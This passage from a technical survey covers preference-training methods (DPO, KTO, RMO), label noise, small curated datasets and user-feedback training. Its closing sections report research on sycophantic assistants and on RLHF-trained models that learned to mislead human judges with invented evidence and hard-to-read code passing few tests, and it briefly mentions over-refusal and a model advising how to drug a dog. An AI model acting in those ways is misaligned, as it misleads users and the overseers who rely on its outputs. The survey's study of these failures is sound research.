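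A developer could track the two log-ratios separately, or add a term that rewards the policy for still predicting good text. An older method, SLiC, combines a preference loss with such a term. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared SLiC with DPO on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and DPO did as well or better at every size. The two methods' preference losses also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison whether adding the term to DPO would help.

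### One mark for each answer

Much feedback doesn't come in pairs. A user may give an answer a thumbs down without seeing an alternative. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) to learn from a single good or bad mark for each answer. It is named after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

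*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, which can be written as:

good answer: loss = λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (log-ratio − z)))

bad answer: loss = λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z − log-ratio)))

Here z is the reference point, which Ethayarajh and colleagues base on the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, so the method compares each answer's log-ratio with the average for the policy's own answers. The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers count good and bad examples differently, such as when they have many more of one than the other.

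With z at 0, both weights at 1 and β at 0.1, each answer's KTO loss starts at 0.50. At the same log-ratios of −2 and −10, the clear answer's loss rises to 0.55 and the wrong answer's drops to 0.27. KTO therefore penalises the fall in the clear answer's probability, which DPO ignores, but doesn't rule it out, because the total loss still improves from 1.00 to 0.82. Log-ratios of +2 and −6 would give a slightly better total of 0.80.

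Labelling mistakes also affect the two methods differently. DPO makes its largest updates for the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. In KTO the curve σ flattens at both ends, so an answer far from the reference point has little effect. If a rater marks an excellent answer as bad, and the policy already strongly favours that answer, the mark changes little. The same is true of a correct mark against a bad behaviour that the policy strongly favours.

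To compare KTO and DPO on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. KTO did as well as DPO or better on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even without information about which answers were paired. Even a simplified form of reinforcement learning that gave every chosen answer +1 and every rejected one −1 matched DPO on all but the largest model. The researchers don't claim that any one loss is best for every purpose.

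KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which suggests that a policy can learn mainly from bad ones. But KTO still used some good examples, and making a bad answer less likely only helps if a better one becomes more likely instead. If the policy mostly writes wrong and evasive answers about alcohol, marking the wrong ones as bad will mainly teach it to be evasive.

### Which answers to pair

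Developers can now produce pairs for DPO without human labels. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the chosen and rejected answers. Five answers per prompt work well. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that using more can make the trained model worse, even though it should give a better chosen answer and a more clearly inferior rejected one.

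They measured results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a language model judges whether the tested model's answer wins. The win rates here are corrected for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 23.8% of the time before this training and 45.2% after training on pairs made of the best and worst of 5 answers. The win rate was 46.9% with 20 answers, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

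To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer was causing the problem, the researchers generated 200 answers to each prompt and picked seven: the lowest- and highest-scoring ones, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models. The table gives win rates in percent when the chosen answer was always the highest-scoring one.

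| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two deviations below average | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| One deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Average | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| One deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Two deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

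Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected answer should score two standard deviations below average. This choice does best in every column of their results table, but its advantage varies by model. For the instruct version of Llama, an average answer works almost as well, and for the instruct version of Mistral, even the lowest-scoring answer is less than one point behind. The results show most clearly that the rejected answer shouldn't be close in quality to the chosen one.

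The lowest-scoring answer probably works less well as the rejected example because it is so unusual. The worst of five answers to the question about alcohol might say that a drink or two is fine, which is a mistake worth correcting, but the worst of 400 might be garbled text that the policy almost never writes, so the policy would learn little from being trained to avoid it. This explanation fits the experiments, in which pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best models.

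The researchers also argue mathematically that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows with √(log n), and that the DPO loss provides little training signal when the gap is very wide. This argument is looser, because the DPO loss uses the gap between the policy's log-ratios, not the gap between the reward model's scores.

Their practical recipe is to choose the best of all n answers and reject the worst of five random ones, which they use as a stand-in for an answer scoring two standard deviations below average. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, this seldom hurts results much. Results with this recipe generally improved as n grew from 5 to 200, although one model's dropped slightly at the end. The recipe still relies on the reward model to find the best answer, so an answer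 with a fake citation would become the *chosen* one if it scored highest.

### Reward margins in 2026

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, start with existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They use the policy's own margin, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, to decide which pairs to keep, how to group them and how far apart to push the two answers in each pair.

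Their method removes pairs that the starting model orders wrongly and that a model trained on all the data orders even more wrongly, since the labels on these pairs are probably mistaken. It also drops many of the pairs whose margins stay small after training. (The formula printed in the paper would keep pairs with small margins and drop those with large ones, so it presumably gives the probability of dropping a pair.) The method then arranges the training batches so that each contains a wide range of margins, and adds a term to the loss that penalises margins below the median.

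The researchers tested this on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge how often each trained model's answer beat the original model's. The length-corrected win rate of the smallest Llama model rose from 54.0% with ordinary DPO to 59.8%, and the other three gained 5 to 6 points. Rearranging the batches accounted for 2 to 4 points of these gains, even though it changed no labels and removed no pairs.

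Stronger settings sometimes gave worse results. For the smallest Llama model, removing more than about 10% of the pairs lowered the win rate because this also removed useful examples. Increasing the weight on wider margins kept making the model better at telling chosen from rejected answers, but its win rate peaked and then fell. Like the DPO loss, the added term depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the policy can satisfy it while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

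These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, who found that a wide gap can hurt. Xiao and colleagues varied the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers before training, while Ru and colleagues varied how strongly training separates a given pair. In both cases, a moderate gap worked better than an extreme one.

### Training repeatedly on a model's own outputs

Variety can shrink when models learn from model-written text, even if nobody selects the best answers. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers about the medicine mention liver disease, and a developer trains a new model on 100 of these answers. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the 100 mentions it, and a model that imitated them exactly would then never mention it. If the warning survives this round, it can still disappear in a later one, and further rounds would not bring it back. Researchers call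 this decline model collapse.

Lower-scoring answers become rare faster when only the top-scoring answer is kept. In the earlier example, the curt but correct "No." fell from 30% of answers to 3% in two rounds, which is bad for users who prefer it.

Dong and colleagues found that the variety of the final model's answers depended on how randomly they sampled during training. When they drew eight answers per prompt using the model's own probabilities, the final model's test answers contained about 117,600 different word pairs, up from 110,800 before, at about the same length. When they favoured likely words (a temperature of 0.7), the number fell to 109,400 even though the answers were longer. These counts cover answers to thousands of different questions, so they could be high even if the model always answers the same question in the same way.

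More randomness had hurt results in *STaR*, probably because its filter checked only the final answer and let strange reasoning through. A reward model scores the whole answer, so it can reject a strange one.

A model can also lose skills that its recent training data doesn't cover. Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chatbot only on the best outputs from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. The team reported that adding the best outputs from all earlier versions fixed this, but gave no figures.

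The check between rounds determines whether mistakes build up. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are right, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the policy is trained to imitate the answers that pass, the odds of a right answer triple each round, so the share of right answers rises to 67% and then 86%. If the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 40%. If it passes 60% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the share falls to 33% and then 27%.

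A policy that checks its own outputs risks this decline, because it may accept the mistakes it tends to make. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that majority votes could replace known answers, so their method would need only questions. This could help where the policy is usually right, but training would reinforce its most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

Checks from outside the model, such as known answers, software tests and formal proofs, avoid this problem because they don't share the model's mistakes. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes such feedback as typically low in noise. No program can test advice about a medicine, so a developer would need a pharmacist to check it, or at least a comparison with the manufacturer's leaflet.

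Even a perfect check on correctness doesn't restore a warning about liver disease that the model has stopped writing. Developers can slow such losses by keeping every answer that passes instead of only the highest-scoring one, so that both the clear and the curt answer stay in the data. They can also restore lost content by mixing in human-written text on rare cases.

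## Smaller, more precisely labelled datasets, since 2023

People make labelling mistakes even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. The estimated rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST, nearly 6% for the photographs in ImageNet, and about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw.

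Correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking on the two image datasets studied closely. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger models did better than smaller ones when scored against the original labels and worse when scored against the corrected ones, because they had learned the datasets' recurring labelling errors more thoroughly.

### Confident learning

Rechecking every label would have cost too much, so the team used a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The method uses a model's predictions to find the labels most worth checking.

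The method trains a classifier on part of the dataset and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every example has predictions from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. It then sets each label's threshold at the average probability that the classifier gives that label across the examples that carry it. For each example, the method picks the most probable of the labels that reach their thresholds. If that label differs from the one the example carries, the method counts the example as a likely mistake.

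Suppose a classifier gives "harmless" an average probability of 0.9 for answers labelled harmless, but gives "harmful" an average of only 0.6 for answers labelled harmful. These averages serve as thresholds for finding mistakes. An answer labelled harmless is probably mislabelled if the classifier gives it a 0.65 probability of being harmful, because that is above 0.6. An answer labelled harmful is not flagged if the classifier gives it a 0.7 probability of being harmless, because that is below 0.9. The thresholds correct for a classifier's tendency to be more confident about some labels than others, which is useful when harmful answers are rare.

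Counting the likely mistakes for each pair of labels gives an estimate of how often people confuse one with the other. The method assumes that the rate of confusion depends only on the true label, not on the particular example. That is reasonable for photographs, where people mistake leopards for jaguars much more often than for bathtubs. It is less reasonable for ratings like that of Rater 3, who passed an answer about alcohol because it was evasive. If most raters did the same, the classifier would learn that evasive answers are acceptable, and the method would flag none of them.

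Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example in the test sets, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flags, but it confirmed 82 of 93 in a set of newsgroup posts and only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the method's flags on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors that people recognised. It therefore seems safer to recheck the flagged examples than to delete them all. This still saves a lot of work, since people had to check only 5,440 of the 50,000 ImageNet labels.

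Some of the labels counted as wrong are disputed. Of the 725 labels that crowdworkers rejected in a set of film reviews, only 173 had a clear majority for the opposite label. The crowdworkers could not agree on whether the other 552 reviews were positive or negative.

### A thousand examples, or nine thousand

Wrong labels are one reason to prefer a small dataset that people have checked over a large unchecked one. In 2023, two projects tested how small a fine-tuning set could be.

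In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They wanted varied questions with answers in a consistent style. They took 400 demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. From Stack Exchange they took only top-ranked answers with a score of at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers.

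Crowdworkers compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, so they still preferred GPT-4's in most cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, they rated its answer as good or better 65% of the time. They also generally preferred its answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

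In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised ChatGPT's rating of the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. Training on varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*.

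*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a model, rather than people, to choose the training examples. The researchers started with 52,002 demonstrations that an OpenAI model had written and Stanford University had used to train its Alpaca model. ChatGPT scored each one for accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated LLaMA models fine-tuned on these examples above those fine-tuned on the full set. Three people who compared answers to 160 prompts also favoured the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller set, which won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64. Models fine-tuned on 9,000 random examples did worse than those fine-tuned on the chosen ones, so the benefit came from the selection and not simply from using less data.

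The cutoff had to be strict, because a threshold of 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and produced a model only about as good as one trained on everything. A model trained on all 9,000 chosen examples beat models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, so more data still helped, unlike in the LIMA test, where quality levelled off. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the chosen examples (46.1%) than with the full dataset (47.9%). An accuracy score does not measure coverage, so the discarded examples may have included useful facts that appeared nowhere else.

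### Whether a few examples are enough for safety

Only 13 of the LIMA examples dealt with harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its answers safe, but only 6 out of 10 answers to users with malicious intent. The model did worst when that intent was implicit. In one prompt, the user wanted to secretly put something in the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

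Later work has achieved more with small datasets, mostly by choosing examples more carefully or starting from a model that already tended to refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as training on 40,000 did. Reaching a similar result took 21,566 examples when they were selected by fixed rules and 5,616 when a language model judged them. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 examples, but it strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse, so it can't be used on a model that has only been pretrained.

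Fine-tuning a safe model for another purpose can make it unsafe. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that a single safety example, the smallest number in this section, then fully restored safety in tests on five models. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that a model may still know what is unsafe after its behaviour has changed, which could explain this result. One example could be enough to restore the safe behaviour, but it couldn't have taught the model that knowledge in the first place.

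A model that learns to behave safely from a few examples may also lose that behaviour easily. *LoX* (2025) trained models on different numbers of safety examples and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on 22,500 safety examples, compared with 15% for the model trained on 65,600. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that including too many safety examples in later fine-tuning made models refuse harmless requests.

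A developer may need very few examples to train a model to refuse an obvious request for poison. If the developer expects customers to fine-tune the model afterwards, it will probably need many more examples, or a plan to repair the model after each fine-tuning.

### Whether a few examples are enough for hard tasks

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured style and reasoning separately on tasks such as mathematics. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept improving with more examples. Fine-tuning also helped models use facts newer than their pretraining data. The LIMA test may have missed this because its judges rated the overall helpfulness of answers, which depends a lot on style.

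Some small sets have nonetheless produced large gains in reasoning. *DataRx* cites LIMO and s1, two sets of difficult, carefully chosen problems, as examples. Whether a small set is enough depends partly on what the model can already do. If it can solve a kind of problem but seldom uses the right approach, a few good examples may be enough to make it use that approach more often.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea measurable, using the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task with access to the model. For pretrained models, programs of a few kilobytes could reach strong scores on mathematics, translation and following instructions, but the best scores often took megabytes or gigabytes. After further training, the same high scores took less than a kilobyte. On this account, later training can make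 a large practical difference even if it is superficial in the sense that it adds little information.

For tasks with checkable outcomes, developers can also combine a few demonstrations with automatic checking. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a few demonstrations taught a 1-billion-parameter model only the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

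### What wrong comparisons do to a reward

Most of these experiments concern demonstrations. In a comparison, a mistake reverses the lesson, because the worse answer becomes the preferred one.

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer the clear answer about alcohol to the curt one, but 20% of labels get flipped at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button or stop reading. The clear answer then wins when a judge prefers it and the label is right, or when a judge prefers the curt one and the label is flipped:

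0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The recorded data show a preference of 74% instead of 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the reward model learns a gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 instead of log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If RLHF with β = 1 then reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the odds of the clear answer by 2.8 instead of 9.

Random flips also compress large differences more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, even an answer that every careful judge prefers wins only 80% of recorded comparisons, which limits any difference to 1.39. A reward model trained on such data would underestimate how much better a correct warning is than a dangerous mistake.

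More comparisons don't remove the effect of flipped labels, because the better answer's share of wins settles at 74%. But the better answer stays ahead, and more comparisons make it less likely that chance puts the wrong answer first. A developer who knows that 20% of labels are flipped can also recover the true preference: (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

A bias that raters share has a different effect. If raters compare the clear answer with the one from the earlier example that has a fake citation, and have no time to check the address, 70% of them might prefer the wrong answer. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer in each case.

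| Votes | Careful judges | 20% of labels flipped at random | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 16% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 2% |

With 25 votes, the random errors almost disappear, and the biased raters are almost certain to be wrong. Developers seldom collect 25 votes on the same pair, but a reward model averages in a similar way across many pairs that resemble each other, so a larger dataset only teaches it a shared bias more reliably. (Deliberately planted labels don't average out either.)

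Developers who suspect random errors can collect more labels, but to correct a bias that the labellers share, they have to change the question, the instructions or the labellers themselves.

### Separate labels for help and harm

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When a user asks how to get the most effective poison, an answer that explains how is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. A single label would combine these judgements, and annotators might weigh them differently without anyone knowing.

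The dataset contains about 44,600 prompts, 265,000 answers to them and 166,800 comparisons. Each unsafe answer has one or more of 19 harm labels, such as cybercrime, animal abuse or privacy violation, and a severity level. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law or calls for professional help. Severe harm often affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Nearly three quarters of the unsafe answers are rated moderate.

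Ji and colleagues also asked whether each answer was harmful at all, which provides a common zero point that comparisons lack. They trained a second model to score harm, with an extra term in its loss that pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. This zero matched how people divided safe answers from unsafe ones fairly well, so a filter could use such a score.

Models trained on the separate labels improved more than models trained on the combined ones. For Llama 3, the trained model's answers beat the original model's on harmlessness 92.5% of the time with separate labels and 86.8% with combined labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 87.8% and 82.5%. However, the training algorithm also differed between the two, so we can't tell how much of the additional improvement came from the labels.

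Ji and colleagues also trained an output filter on the data. It classified 93% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 88% for Meta's Llama Guard 2. The comparison probably favours the new filter, since they trained it on their own definitions of harm. The filter was much worse at judging severity. It identified 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones, though its overall accuracy on severity was 85% because most answers were either safe or moderate.

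More detailed labels are also harder to apply consistently. Ji and colleagues found that economic crime and white-collar crime often appeared together, with a correlation of 0.55, and that annotators disagreed about categories. If two labels lead to the same action, such as filtering at the same threshold, there is little reason to make people choose between them.

### Comparisons labelled by models

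Splitting the question multiplies the number of labels needed, and people label slowly. In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a set of about one million Chinese comparisons without human labelling. They collected 92,784 questions, had 15 language models answer each one, and had a model drawn from a pool of eight score the answers. They dropped answers that scored below 5 out of 10 and paired two remaining answers only if their scores differed by at least two points.

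The scoring models used written criteria that depended on the task, such as whether code would run or whether a mathematical solution was complete. This is a form of rubric, and it addresses a known weakness of plain scores. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that annotators use numerical scales inconsistently and tend to choose scores near the middle. Separate criteria also let developers see why an answer lost points and change the weights later without collecting new labels. But a rubric's omissions are applied consistently too, so if no criterion covers fake web addresses, even a million labels can fail to record them.

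Three postgraduate students checked 240 of the pairs and accepted 90.8%, with the lowest rate, 85%, in mathematics. If the whole set is similar, a person would reject roughly 90,000 of its pairs.

Wu and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on their data and on five earlier Chinese preference sets. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 on AlignBench, a test of Chinese reasoning and language tasks.

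| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.96 |
| COIG-P | 5.47 |
| ZAKE | 5.11 |
| Zhihu-Rlhf-3k | 4.75 |
| Huozi | 4.75 |
| RLHF-CN | 3.79 |
| CVALUES | 3.54 |

Four of the five earlier sets made the model worse, including two large ones, RLHF-CN (344,000 pairs) and CVALUES (145,000). This is good evidence that a developer should test a preference set before relying on it. It is weaker evidence about which set is best, because GPT-4o, the judge, was also one of the models that labelled COIG-P and may favour answers that match its own preferences. AlignBench also has no section on safety, so a set that trains a model to be cautious could lower the score and still be useful.

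Training only on COIG-P's mathematics or only on its code lowered the model's overall score, while the full mixture worked best. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers also worked better than a lower or higher minimum. This agrees with the earlier finding that a moderate difference between the two answers works better than an extreme one.

### Keeping only the clear preferences

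Human comparisons have no scores to filter by, but a reward model can supply them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on all their comparisons and used it to score both answers in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the widest gaps between the two scores.

Most datasets record one vote per pair of outputs, so a 55% preference looks the same as a 95% one. To measure a nearly even preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer would need 97 votes on the same pair. Leaving out the pairs for which a single vote is most misleading is much cheaper.

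The gaps did seem to identify such pairs. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original human label 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, and less than half the time for the fifth with the narrowest.

The researchers used the new reward models to train three policies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred each policy's answer to the one the human labeller had chosen.

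| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset of clear pairs | Share of pairs kept as clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |

Clear pairs did best for every policy. The exact margins are less certain, because Lin and colleagues report the best subset size for each policy. One random subset also beat the full set by more than four points, and since a random subset is no cleaner than the full set, differences of that size may be partly luck. Keeping too few pairs hurt performance, probably because the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference.

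The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiments. It is meant to show that pairs with large and similar gaps bring the usual loss closest to the loss a developer would get from unlimited votes, but it multiplies two averages as if they were independent when both depend on the same gap.

The method also removes close calls rather than mistakes. It uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction, so a pair passes the filter even if the reward model scores the rejected response much higher. Ru and colleagues' method, which drops pairs that a trained model ranks in the opposite order to their labels, is closer to confident learning. Both methods depend on a model trained on the original labels, so neither is likely to find a mistake that most raters make. Some calls are close because two groups of users want different things, as with the curt "No." and the full explanation. Removing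 those pairs makes the data look more consistent but doesn't settle the disagreement.

### Experts, crowdworkers and models as labellers

Models label data much more cheaply than people do. If a person needed one minute per comparison, labelling a million pairs once would take almost 17,000 hours. At the roughly $13 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid their students, that would cost about $220,000. The 28 full-time annotators behind PKU-SafeRLHF would need about 15 weeks to do the same work. They earned an estimated $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice the local minimum wage. Ji and colleagues combined these annotators' work with labels from AI, and report that this made the labels more consistent.

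Agreement rates give no strong reason to prefer human raters to GPT-4. In the LIMA project, crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the researchers 81%, while the researchers agreed with each other 78%. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers 78% of the time and with the researchers 79%. These figures come from only 50 comparisons, and the scoring gave half a point when just one of two judges called a tie, so the differences between them mean little, and they aren't comparable with the lower figures from earlier projects.

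The labellers differ more clearly in how their mistakes are related. GPT-4's repeated judgements almost always agreed, so asking it 25 times is hardly better than asking it once. Twenty-five crowdworkers working separately give partly independent opinions. Using several models helps if they have different biases, but each question in COIG-P went to one scoring model at a time, and all eight may be biased towards long, orderly answers. Wu and colleagues note that models may also favour answers that resemble their own.

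Experts matter most where everyone else is likely to make the same mistake. A pharmacist can be relied on to know how long to wait after the last dose of a particular medicine, but 25 crowdworkers or eight models might all get it wrong. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that medical, legal and financial uses need further labels from specialists. Expertise seems to add little on everyday prompts, though. In LIMA, the researchers who designed the project agreed with each other no more often than crowdworkers did.

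A sensible division of labour would therefore have models label most of the routine comparisons, people recheck pairs where models disagree or a method like confident learning flags a possible error, and experts handle only the subjects where a confident error is dangerous. People should also check a random sample of the unflagged labels to find mistakes that the models share.

Working conditions also affect how well people do this work. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* describes a Guardian article in which raters complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". Some had to assess answers to medical questions they weren't qualified to judge. The SlashGear writer, who had done similar work for several companies, also found the time too short for careful answers. These people chose to speak, so their accounts can't show how common such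 conditions are.

They do describe how both types of error could arise. A hurried rater will sometimes click the wrong answer, and if none of the raters has medical training, most of them may choose the answer about alcohol that sounds most confident.

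## User approval as a training signal and its failures, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot users can rate the answers to their own questions with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without pay, whereas hired labellers compare two answers to someone else's question. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three reasons this feedback attracts developers: it is free, so training can continue without costly labelling; satisfied users tend to use the product more; and it helps developers adapt a model to individual tastes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) add that hired annotators follow written guidelines and may not share the priorities of everyday users. User feedback also stays current, since people ask about a new medicine, for example, as soon as a doctor prescribes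 it.

The volume of feedback is large even though few users react. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, the reaction that Han and colleagues studied. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them received one message a week and 0.1% of those messages got a reaction, OpenAI would collect 500,000 judgements a week, about three times the number of comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF.

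### What a reaction measures

Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these reactions. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

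The team chose hearts because they were linked to users coming back. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. But people who already like a product may both react more and return more, so the answers they hearted may not be why they stayed.

Suppose that the user who asks about alcohol is going to a wedding this evening and hopes to hear yes. If 1,000 such users saw each of the four answers, they might react like this:

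| Answer | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Correct but curt | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| Flattering and evasive | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| Confident and wrong | 15 | 5 | +10 |

The flattering answer gets the best ratings from users because it disappoints almost none of them. Some users press thumbs down on the clear answer because they didn't want to hear it. The wrong answer also pleases users, but a few check the leaflet and find the mistake. Most users rate an answer within seconds, before they can know whether the advice was safe, and someone who feels ill the next morning is unlikely to change her rating. The three hired raters had no personal stake in the answer, and two of them rejected the flattering one.

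Like comparisons between responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't record how serious a mistake is, so a thumbs-down for a response that put a user in hospital counts no more than one for a response whose tone the user disliked.

### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive comments on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

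To test whether human judgements could be responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

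The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 drafts. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging replies to somebody else's mistake.

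Best-of-n selection with this reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common, while reinforcement learning against it made others more common. Sharma and colleagues also found that the reward model selected less sycophantic answers when they put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation it scored.

People can also approve of a wrong answer because they don't notice the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers, reading comprehension and programming. They then paid people to judge the outputs, with a bonus for judging correctly, and gave them three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

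| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes by users of a public chatbot site | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements made without a time limit | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests judges had time to write. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the models misled people far less, so the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be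 misled in the same way.

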